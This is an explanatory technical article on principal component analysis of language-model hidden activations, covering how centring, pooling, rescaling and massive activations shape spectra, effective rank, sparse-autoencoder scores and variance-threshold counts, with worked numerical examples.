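# Principal component structure of hidden activations in language models

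## What does principal component analysis measure in a model's activations?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of points in many dimensions spreads out most. Researchers apply it to the hidden activations of large language models, the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. PCA produces a set of orthogonal directions, the principal components (PC1, PC2 and so on), and a spectrum, which lists the amount of spread along each. Researchers try to estimate from the spectrum how many dimensions a model uses at a given point in its computation, and try to learn from the directions what the activations encode, for instance whether the activations for true and false statements lie in different regions.

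PCA measures only the variance in a particular set of activations. Treating a high-variance direction as important is a further assumption. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) lists this assumption among the method's premises and warns that it is strong and sometimes wrong.

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how these turn tokens into vectors. The model has a table with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in its vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector, called its embedding. The width $d$ is the same everywhere in the model. It is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and 1,024 in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B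 from Alibaba.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text. Each of its "heads" computes a weighted sum over the vectors at the current and all earlier positions, with weights that depend on how well the current vector matches each one, and passes the sum through a learned matrix. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.

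Neither block replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to it:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{\text{old}} + \text{Attention}(\ldots), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its state after any layer is the embedding plus every update so far (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). A text of 20 tokens produces 20 residual-stream vectors after each of the 32 layers, and most of the work on spectra uses these vectors as the hidden activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

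Modern transformers normalise the copy of a vector that goes into each block, but not the vector in the residual stream. Stream vectors at different tokens can therefore have very different lengths, which matters a good deal for PCA.

### The data matrix and its decomposition

To run PCA, a researcher stacks $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns. A row can stand for one token or, if the researcher keeps a single vector per text, for a whole statement. The next step is to subtract from each column its mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. Call the result $X_c$. The covariance matrix is then

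$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} X_c^{\top} X_c ,$$

a $d \times d$ table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates everywhere else.

PC1 is the direction along which the rows of $X_c$ have the most variance. Each later component is the direction of most variance among those orthogonal to all earlier components. Shlens shows that these directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, so no search is needed to find them, and that each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its eigenvector.

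In practice most people skip the covariance matrix and take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred data, $X_c = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are the principal components. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \ldots$, and each row of $U\Sigma$ gives one activation's coordinates along the components. Putting the decomposition into the formula for $C$ gives the link between the two lists of numbers, and with it the explained variance share of a component:

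$$\lambda_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n-1}, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

In a toy model with $d = 3$, 11 activations have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, so the total variance is 10. Each singular value is the square root of ten times the corresponding eigenvalue, because $n - 1 = 10$.

| Component | Eigenvalue (variance) | Explained variance share | Singular value |
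|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 6 | 60% | 7.75 |
| PC2 | 3 | 30% | 5.48 |
| PC3 | 1 | 10% | 3.16 |

A plot of singular values always looks flatter than a plot of eigenvalues from the same data. When the first eigenvalue is twice the second, the first singular value is only about 1.4 times the second. The axis label is therefore worth checking before judging whether a spectrum is steep. The difference also affects any rule that counts components by variance thresholds or by ratios between neighbouring values.

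Singular values also grow with the sample size. If 101 activations had the same covariance matrix, the first singular value would be about 24.5 instead of 7.75, but each component's share of the variance would stay the same. Rotating the whole cloud changes neither the singular values nor the shares. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so which side of PC1 a group of activations falls on has no meaning. A centred matrix of $n$ activations has at most $n-1$ non-zero singular values, so 11 activations from Llama 3.1 8B can show at most 10 components, however many of its 4,096 dimensions the model uses.

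### Soft counts of dimensions

How many dimensions does the 6-3-1 cloud occupy? Strictly three, since no eigenvalue is zero. But the third contributes little, and researchers often want a number that reflects that. Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance along each. Two of them are common in work on language models. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

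$$\text{PR} = \frac{(6+3+1)^2}{6^2+3^2+1^2} = \frac{100}{46} \approx 2.17$$

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares $p_k$:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big) = \exp(0.898) \approx 2.45$$

Both would be 3 if the three eigenvalues were equal, and 1 if only one were above zero. The participation ratio is lower here because squaring gives the largest eigenvalue more weight.

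"Effective rank" has two meanings in the current literature, depending on which matrix it is computed from. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* introduced the measure, which is based on the entropy over a matrix's singular values. In the example, their formula gives 2.45 when applied to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, and about 2.82 when applied to the centred data matrix. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses the covariance matrix of centred features, while *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses the matrix of tokens by dimensions.

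The gap is small in three dimensions but can be very large in a real model. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, computed both versions at layer 14 of an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B. On the same centred activations, the eigenvalue version gave 1.06 out of 1,024 dimensions and the singular-value version gave about 121. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the layer had collapsed onto a line. The two differ so much because one direction held 99.5% of the variance, and taking square roots to get singular values shrinks its lead over the other thousand or so directions.

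### Choices that change the result

PCA's output depends on several decisions the researcher makes when building the activation matrix, so it is less objective than PCA's lack of tunable parameters makes it look.

**Centring.** Suppose the 11 activations in the example have a mean vector of length 10 that points along PC3, the direction of least variance. With centring, the squared singular values are 60, 30 and 10. Without it, the mean adds $11 \times 10^2 = 1{,}100$ to the last of them, which becomes 1,110 out of a total of 1,200. The old PC3 now comes first with 92.5% of the total, and the old PC1 has 5%. The uncentred result mostly reflects where the mean lies, rather than how the activations vary around it, which is what centred PCA measures.

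Well-known work uses both centred and uncentred activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) decomposes uncentred activations, so the share it reports for the leading component is a share of total squared length, not of variance, though the formula looks identical. Centring can change the direction of a trend. When Wang damaged a model by training it at too high a learning rate, effective rank computed from singular values fell in all three training runs with uncentred activations, but rose in two of the three with centred activations.

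A model has no single spectrum, because the spectrum varies by layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, using centred data. It was 5% at the embeddings, about 93% after the fourth layer, 45% after the eleventh, and 6% after the final normalisation. Some researchers pool layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded Llama 3.1 8B before each attention block and each feed-forward block, and put the resulting 64 vectors per text into one matrix. The variance then includes differences between early and late layers as well as differences between texts.

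The share of variance that PC1 explains can depend on which token positions are included. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2 when they used every token, but only 4% when they left out the first token of each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving out the first token barely changed PC1's share (99.9% against 99.7%). The cause is massive activations, which are extreme values at a few tokens. In GPT-2 they occur mainly at the first token. Many studies avoid this issue by using one vector per text. Fernando and Guitchounts use the last token's vector, which can draw on all earlier tokens through attention. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) instead averages the vectors over all the tokens of a generated response, at the second-to-last layer. Averaging removes the variation between tokens within a response, so the components describe how whole responses differ.

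Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues decompose one text at a time and average the results, while most others pool activations from many texts. Pooling adds variance from the differences between the texts' means to the average variance within each text. For example, two texts might each have 11 activations, with variances of 6, 3 and 1 along the same three principal axes, and means 3 units on either side of the origin along the third axis. That axis holds 10% of the variance in each text, but about 55% in the pooled data, where it becomes PC1. If one text is a recipe and the other a court judgment, the new PC1 mainly separates the two texts and reflects little of the variation within either.

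The soft counts do not simply add, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes for effective rank. In this example, the effective rank is 2.45 within each text and 1 between the texts' means, but the pooled value is about 2.7 rather than their sum of 3.45.

A researcher can also rescale every activation to the same length before PCA, so that a few very long vectors no longer dominate. At layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that this raised the covariance effective rank from 1.06 to 309 and cut the leading component's share of variance from 99.5% to under 6%. At the last layer it changed the effective rank very little (192.9 before, 192.2 after), presumably because Wang took those activations after the model's final normalisation. Rescaling removes any information that the model encodes in a vector's length, so PCA then measures only how the activations vary in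 direction, which may or may not be what the researcher wants to study.

A bare statement such as "PC1 explains 90% of the variance" is thus close to uninterpretable without the recipe behind it.

### Activations and weights

Researchers also apply the SVD to a model's weight matrices, and sometimes use the same terms, such as spectrum and effective rank, to describe the results. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The singular values of a weight matrix show how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. They don't depend on the text the model is processing, whereas the spectrum of activations depends on both the weights and the text. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses the effective rank of weight matrices to predict how much compression degrades a model.

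The spectrum of a weight matrix and the spectrum of the activations do not determine each other. In three dimensions, a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has a flat spectrum of three equal singular values, but 6-3-1 activations that pass through it remain 6-3-1. A matrix that shrinks the first axis by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$ and the second by $\sqrt{3}$ has an uneven spectrum, but it turns the same activations into a cloud with equal variance in every direction. A claim that a model's weights have low rank is therefore no evidence that its activations do.

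### Probes, AUC and sparse autoencoders

PCA does not use labels. Applied to activations for a thousand statements, it will put truth on PC1 only if truth happens to be the largest source of variance among them. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations to predict, say, true or false, so it can pick out a direction with very little variance if the two classes separate along it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on small transformers. It uses PCA to count the dimensions that the activations occupy, and linear regression, a probe for continuous quantities, to test what those dimensions encode.

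A common score for a probe, or for any single direction, is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Delisle and Tan's SAEs have four times as many directions as the model has dimensions, with about 64 active for any one token. PCA with $k$ components gives the smallest squared error any fixed set of $k$ directions can achieve. An SAE can use a different few directions for every token, and they need not be orthogonal, so it can represent more separate features than the space has dimensions.

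## What do activation spectra look like, and why does one component dominate?

In the middle layers of many language models, one direction holds nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan measured this in ten open models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They ran five million tokens of Wikipedia text through each model, cutting off each passage at 128 tokens, and recorded the residual stream after the middle layer. They subtracted the mean of these vectors and computed the first principal component (PC1) from the first 50,000. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The next lowest was Gemma-2-2B at 78%, while GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B were at about 97%. Size doesn't seem to explain the differences, since the share was 93% in Pythia-160M, far higher than in Gemma-2-9B, which is more than fifty times as large.

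### The spectrum from layer to layer

Delisle and Tan compared PC1's rise and fall across the layers of Pythia-160M with its profile in an untrained model. They ran the same 88 articles (about 66,000 activations) through the trained model and three copies with random weights. The figures below cover most of the twelve layers, counted from 1.

| Residual stream after | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained |
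|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 2 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 3 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 5 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 9 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 12 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

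In the untrained copies, PC1 stays at 4–5% at every depth. This is about 30 times the 0.13% that an even spectrum over 768 dimensions would give, probably because a few very common tokens such as "the" make up several percent of any English text, and their repeated vectors add variance along a few directions. But the architecture and the text together produce far less than 93%, so the dominant component must come from training. It appears early in training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 410M and 6.9B had already compressed by around step 1,000 of 143,000.

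The rest of the spectrum looks much more ordinary, with no second dominant component. After layer 5, PC1 explains 93.3% of the variance, and PC2 explains about a ninth of the remaining 6.7%.

The larger Pythia-1.4B has a similar profile. PC1 accounts for 94% of the variance after the fourth layer and 93% after the thirteenth, but only 11% after the last of its 24 layers, even before the final normalisation.

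### How one long vector takes over a spectrum

One component dominates because of massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates that make a few tokens' vectors enormously long. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the length of the first token's vector through six models on 7,500 school maths problems. In the early layers of most of these models, that length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy of the spectrum collapses at the same layer. Across layers, changes in the vector's length and changes in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Code, ordinary prose and harder maths problems gave similar results.

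They also proved that the collapse has to happen. Take a single text and stack its token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, without centring. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_i$ the others. The theorem uses three quantities:

- $M = \|x_0\|^2$, the squared length of the first token's vector;
- $R = \sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2$, the total squared length of all the other vectors;
- $\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. This is the fraction of the other tokens' squared length that lies along the first token's direction, and it falls between 0 and 1.

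The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ equals the largest value that $\|Xv\|^2$ can reach for any direction $v$ of length 1. Any particular choice of $v$ therefore gives a lower bound. Choose the first token's own direction, $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$. Multiplying $X$ by this $v$ projects every row onto that direction. The first row gives $\|x_0\|$, and every other row gives $\|x_i\|\cos\theta_i$. Squaring and adding these numbers yields

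$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; M + \alpha R .$$

The squared singular values sum to $M + R$, so the leading component's share of the total is at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first token's activation vector has length 100, the other 99 vectors have length 1, and $\alpha = 0.05$. Then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 99$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least 10,004.95 out of a total of 10,099. One direction therefore holds over 99% of the total, however much the other 99 vectors differ from each other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive a corresponding upper bound on the entropy, which here limits the effective rank (computed from squared singular values) to 1.10.

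The alignment term barely matters in this case, since the bound would still be 99.0% with $\alpha = 0$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound is also nearly exact without $\alpha$ in the middle layers of two real models, Pythia 410M and LLaMA3 8B. In Pythia 410M's early layers, before the first token's norm grows, the bound is too loose to be informative.

The guaranteed share depends on the squared length of the long vector relative to the sum of the others' squared lengths. If the first token in the example had length 10 instead of 100, the share would drop to 53%. This explains much of the decline in late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the other tokens' vectors start growing at around 40–60% of the model's depth, and that the ratio between the first token's length and theirs falls from over 1,000 to under 10. The final normalisation then brings every vector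 to a similar length, which removes the first token's remaining advantage. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the model creates the same imbalance by shortening every vector except the first.

PC1's share of the variance also depends on the length of the text. If the first token's vector has length 100 and the other 9,999 have length 1, PC1 is guaranteed only 52% of the variance (again with $\alpha = 0.05$). Delisle and Tan's data show this dilution in Pythia-160M. At one middle layer, PC1 explained 88% of the variance with 128-token chunks, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to the rest fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49, or roughly fourfold each time the text became four times longer. This is about what we would expect if each text contained the same number of very long vectors regardless of its length. The headline range of 70–99.9% comes from passages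 of at most 128 tokens, so it may overstate how dominant PC1 is in the long contexts used in practice.

### Why centring doesn't remove it

The theorem applies to the uncentred activations of a single text, whereas Delisle and Tan pooled activations from thousands of texts and centred them. Centring subtracts the mean, but this barely weakens the dominant component, because the long vectors are so rare that the mean is far from them.

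Pooling many texts like the 100-token example shows this. If the long vector is the same in every text and the short ones scatter evenly around the origin, the mean lies one hundredth of the way to the long vector, at length 1. After centring, the long vectors still have length 99. The variance along their direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 10{,}000 = 99$, and the short vectors add about 1 in total across all directions, so PC1's share is again about 99%.

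This argument only works if the long vectors point the same way in different texts. If every text had its own direction, pooling would spread the variance over many components. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B with inputs from several tasks. Once the first token's vector became massive, its direction was nearly identical across inputs and stayed that way through the following layers. This common direction can't simply come from one fixed embedding, because Qwen3-4B has no special start-of-text marker and the first token is an ordinary word that changes from input to input.

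Delisle and Tan's measurements in Pythia-1.4B are consistent with this. PC1 of the centred data is almost parallel to the subtracted mean, with an absolute cosine of 0.95. An activation's coordinate along PC1 is also close to a measure of its length, with an absolute correlation above 0.999.

Shi and colleagues also found that the long vector in Qwen3-4B emerges at layer 7, in two steps. First, the normalisation before the feed-forward block rescales each token's vector and multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. At this layer the first token's values are concentrated on the coordinates with the largest weights, so its vector comes out much larger than those of the other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies it again, to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others. The vector stays large after that because every later layer only adds to the residual stream, and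 the additions are small by comparison.

They argue that a single layer plays this role across model families, but this looks oversimplified. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in several stages, and in Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 21% to 93% over two layers.

### Removing the long vectors

If massive activations cause the dominant component, preventing them should make it disappear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3 8B by removing only the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token.

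The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others at all depths. Normally it is at least a hundred times longer (the paper gives both a hundred and a thousand). The entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The change also eliminated the model's attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token. Previously, 85–100% of the heads in the affected layers were sinks.

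In the models that build up massive activations in stages, removing one stage weakened the compression and removing all of them eliminated it. The link to attention sinks is less certain, since in some models the sinks remained after the compression was gone. For the spectrum, these results are direct causal evidence that one block's update to one token accounts for the compression.

A cheaper test is to leave the first position of each text out of the data, as Delisle and Tan did for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their results for other models show how much can depend on the start marker:

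| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B behaves like GPT-2 with its usual start-of-text marker. Without the marker, it evidently produces massive activations at later tokens as well. Gemma-2-2B depends on its start marker in a simpler way. Its top component's share falls from 77% to 15% when the analysis leaves out special tokens, and to 9% when the input has no marker.

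Like Qwen, the Pythia models have massive activations beyond the first position. In one sample from Pythia-1.4B, first positions made up 1.3% of the tokens. In another, 2.9% of the tokens had unusually long vectors, or about two per text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that several massive tokens could produce several large singular values. But PC2 holds under 1% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, so the long vectors there must point in nearly the same direction.

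Filtering activations by length is more reliable than filtering them by position. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed only 0.8% of the tokens, but PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. At those layers, cutoffs of five, ten and twenty times the median all removed the same tokens. At layer 30, however, the long vectors were between ten and twenty times the median length, so a cutoff of twenty removed nothing and left PC1 at 75%.

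The same thing happens in image models. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, PC1 holds 96% of the variance across image patches. In a version trained with registers, it holds 4%. Registers are extra tokens that carry no part of the image, and outliers can form in them instead of in the patch tokens.

### What a dominant component hides

When one direction holds nearly all the variance, any score that weights errors by variance mostly measures how well a method handles that direction. Rules for counting components have the same problem. A 90% variance threshold keeps only PC1 in most of these models, and cutting the spectrum at its largest gap separates PC1 from the rest.

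Delisle and Tan worked out how large the distortion is for sparse autoencoders, which people commonly grade by the fraction of variance they fail to reconstruct. Write $w_1$ for PC1's share of the variance. The total unexplained fraction $F$ is a weighted average of the unexplained fraction along PC1 and the unexplained fraction everywhere else:

$$F_{\text{total}} = w_1\,F_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,F_{\text{rest}} .$$

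An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, since most of its training loss depends on it. Setting $F_{\text{PC1}}$ to zero gives

$$\frac{F_{\text{rest}}}{F_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1},$$

which Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor. The formula matched their measurements to within 0.2%.

| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
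| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.850% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.738% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.096% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.286% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside PC1. A reconstruction of Qwen's activations from only their mean and PC1 would already explain 99.89%. The Gemma-2-9B SAE leaves about 180 times as much of the total variance unexplained (6.67% against 0.037%), but it explains a larger share of the variance outside PC1.

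The factor is very sensitive to PC1's share near the top of the range. It doubles from 500 to 1,000 as the share rises from 99.8% to 99.9%, so readers can't correct the score if a paper gives the share only as "over 99%".

PC1 also made it harder to tell which SAE features matter. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model, differing only in random seed, and ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed that feature. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random, although one would expect the most important features to appear in every run.

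Their explanation is that an SAE can build the PC1 direction from many sets of partly aligned features whose components perpendicular to PC1 cancel, and training with a different seed produces a different set. Removing one feature from such a set breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so that feature ranks higher. When they removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in every affected model. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% recurred without this correction.

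Not every published SAE has this problem. Delisle and Tan found typical ratios of only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Preprocessing explains at least part of why these ratios are so low. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs first rescale each activation to a standard length, and one of them has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones.

### Attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and single layers

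The residual stream's spectrum need not resemble the spectra of the outputs that blocks add to it. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected ten million vectors each of attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. They centred the vectors and computed the effective rank from the singular values. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, while feed-forward outputs and the residual stream were both at around 90%. They found a similar gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

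Two choices by Wang and colleagues explain most of the conflict between the 90% figure and Delisle and Tan's finding that one direction holds 97% of the variance in the same model at almost the same depth. Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, which should remove the massive ones. They also computed effective rank from singular values instead of variances. Suppose PC1 held 97% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions and the other components shared the rest equally. The effective rank would be 1.5 if computed from variances, but about 2,760, or 67% of the dimensions, if computed from singular values.

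The exclusion must also have mattered. Wang and colleagues report that every singular value of the residual stream was above 1% of the largest one. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance, at most about 310 of the other 4,095 singular values could have been that large. Their 90% therefore describes variation among ordinary tokens, while the 97% applies when the sample includes a few extraordinary ones.

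Attention outputs also have lower rank when measured by how many components are needed to preserve the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues replaced each kind of activation with a version built from only its leading components. For attention outputs, the top 39% of components recovered 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting the activation. The same recovery took 95% of the components for feed-forward outputs and 97% for the residual stream.

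The main reason seems to be the learned matrix that maps the heads' results back into the residual stream. In a model with $H$ heads and a $d$-dimensional residual stream, each head can write into at most $d/H$ dimensions, so together the heads can fill all $d$ only if their subspaces don't overlap. In practice they do overlap, and the matrix also shrinks some directions much more than others. Wang and colleagues separated the variance of the combined head results from the scaling by this matrix, and found that the matrix accounts for most of the drop in the tail of the spectrum.

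Feed-forward outputs probably look quite different with the outliers left in, at least at some layers. Shi and colleagues found that the feed-forward block produces the massive vector, so a single direction should also dominate the block's unfiltered output at the layer where this happens.

A layer's whole contribution is the sum of its attention and feed-forward outputs, and successive contributions partly cancel. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between different layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly reinforcing. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect. In OLMo, whose training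 checkpoints are public, it was absent early in pretraining and then grew.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of −0.2 is around 13 standard deviations out. Patrawala and colleagues also used a fairer baseline, in which they drew each layer's contribution independently from its real outputs. Against that baseline, a typical reversal was only about three standard deviations out. The difference suggests that a layer's contributions are far from evenly spread over the 4,096 dimensions, although a shared average direction could have the same effect. This evidence about dimensionality is indirect, because Patrawala and colleagues measured cosines and not spectra.

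Because the layers' contributions partly cancel, the residual stream's spectrum can't be found by adding up their spectra. For example, if two neighbouring contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, their sum has 20% less squared length than it would if they were orthogonal.

Patrawala and colleagues counted how often a layer noticeably reversed the one before it in Llama 3.1 8B. Most tokens had about eight to eleven such reversals, but the first token, the start-of-text marker, had none. They attribute this to the marker having no earlier context to process. The lack of reversals would also help explain why the marker's massive vector stays in the residual stream for most of the network after a feed-forward block writes it.

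## What does a variance threshold count?

A variance threshold turns a spectrum into a single whole number. The researcher picks a figure $p$, such as 90%, and keeps the fewest leading components whose explained variance shares sum to at least $p$:

$$k(p) = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{share}_j \geq p\Big\}$$

In the 6-3-1 example the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so a 90% threshold keeps two components and a 91% threshold keeps all three. The shares have to be calculated from variances. The singular values are 7.75, 5.48 and 3.16, and the first two make up only 81% of their sum, so using them would give a count of three components at 90%.

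The count $k(p)$ is the smallest number of fixed directions that can reproduce these particular centred activations with a squared error of at most $1-p$ of the total variance. This follows because PCA gives the smallest squared error for any number of fixed directions.

### Where researchers put the cutoff

No value of $p$ is standard, and some researchers choose the number of components first and report the variance afterwards. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, looked for the main ways a model's activations differ across worked solutions to maths problems. They averaged the activations over each solution's tokens at every layer, then joined these averages into one vector per solution (131,072 numbers for Llama 3 8B). They report that the top 5 or 10 components cover over 90% of the variance, and take this as a sign that a few basic reasoning patterns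 dominate.

Because of this averaging, the low count reflects only how whole maths solutions differ from each other. It doesn't carry over to other data. When Kang and colleagues took the last token's activation at layer 15 of Mistral-7B for 1,494 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training), 25 components accounted for only 73% of the variance. The two cases differ in model, layer, pooling and text, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

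Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, fixed the number of components at 30. They gave six models short prompts with word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, rescaled each activation to length 1 and centred the data. The 30 components held between 40% and 90% of the variance, and the paper suggests on this basis that the models work in a low-dimensional subspace. The 90% figure supports this much better than the 40% figure, which leaves most of the variance outside the 30 components. Even 40% is far more than the 0.7% that 30 directions would hold if the variance were spread equally over 4,096, but the prompts all repeat the same question and answer markers, which probably concentrates the variance. Lee and Vijayan point out that explained variance can't show that a model uses these components.

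A third approach is to look for the point where the cumulative curve flattens. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) used this approach to choose 128 components when they modelled the activations of four reasoning models. Before PCA, they rescaled the activations to make different layers and reasoning steps comparable in size.

A cumulative curve always flattens, though, because each component adds no more than the one before it. In a made-up spectrum of 4,096 components where the $k$-th variance is proportional to $1/k$, the variance declines smoothly, yet the first 128 components hold 61% of the total and the next 128 add less than 8%. The curve would seem to level off around 128 on a plot that ends at 256, and further out on a longer plot. Choosing a cutoff this way is fine for shrinking the input to another method, which is what Chang and colleagues needed, but it doesn't estimate how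 many dimensions the model uses.

### One component or 950

The count is especially fragile when one component dominates, as PC1 does in the middle layers of many models because of massive activations. Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance and 1,000 other directions share the remaining 3% equally. A 95% threshold returns 1. If we remove PC1, the same threshold returns 950, because each of the other directions now holds 0.1% of the remaining variance, even though the directions themselves haven't changed.

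| Spectrum | 90% threshold | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 at 97%, 1,000 equal others | 1 | 1 | 335 | 668 |
| PC1 at 94%, 1,000 equal others | 1 | 168 | 668 | 835 |
| PC1 removed | 900 | 950 | 980 | 990 |

A drop of three percentage points in PC1's share is enough to move the 95% count from 1 to 168. In general, if PC1's share is $w_1$ and $p$ is larger than that, a threshold of $p$ on the whole spectrum amounts to a threshold of

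$$\frac{p - w_1}{1 - w_1}$$

on everything except PC1. To cover 95% of the variance outside a PC1 that holds 97%, a researcher would have to set $p$ at 99.85%.

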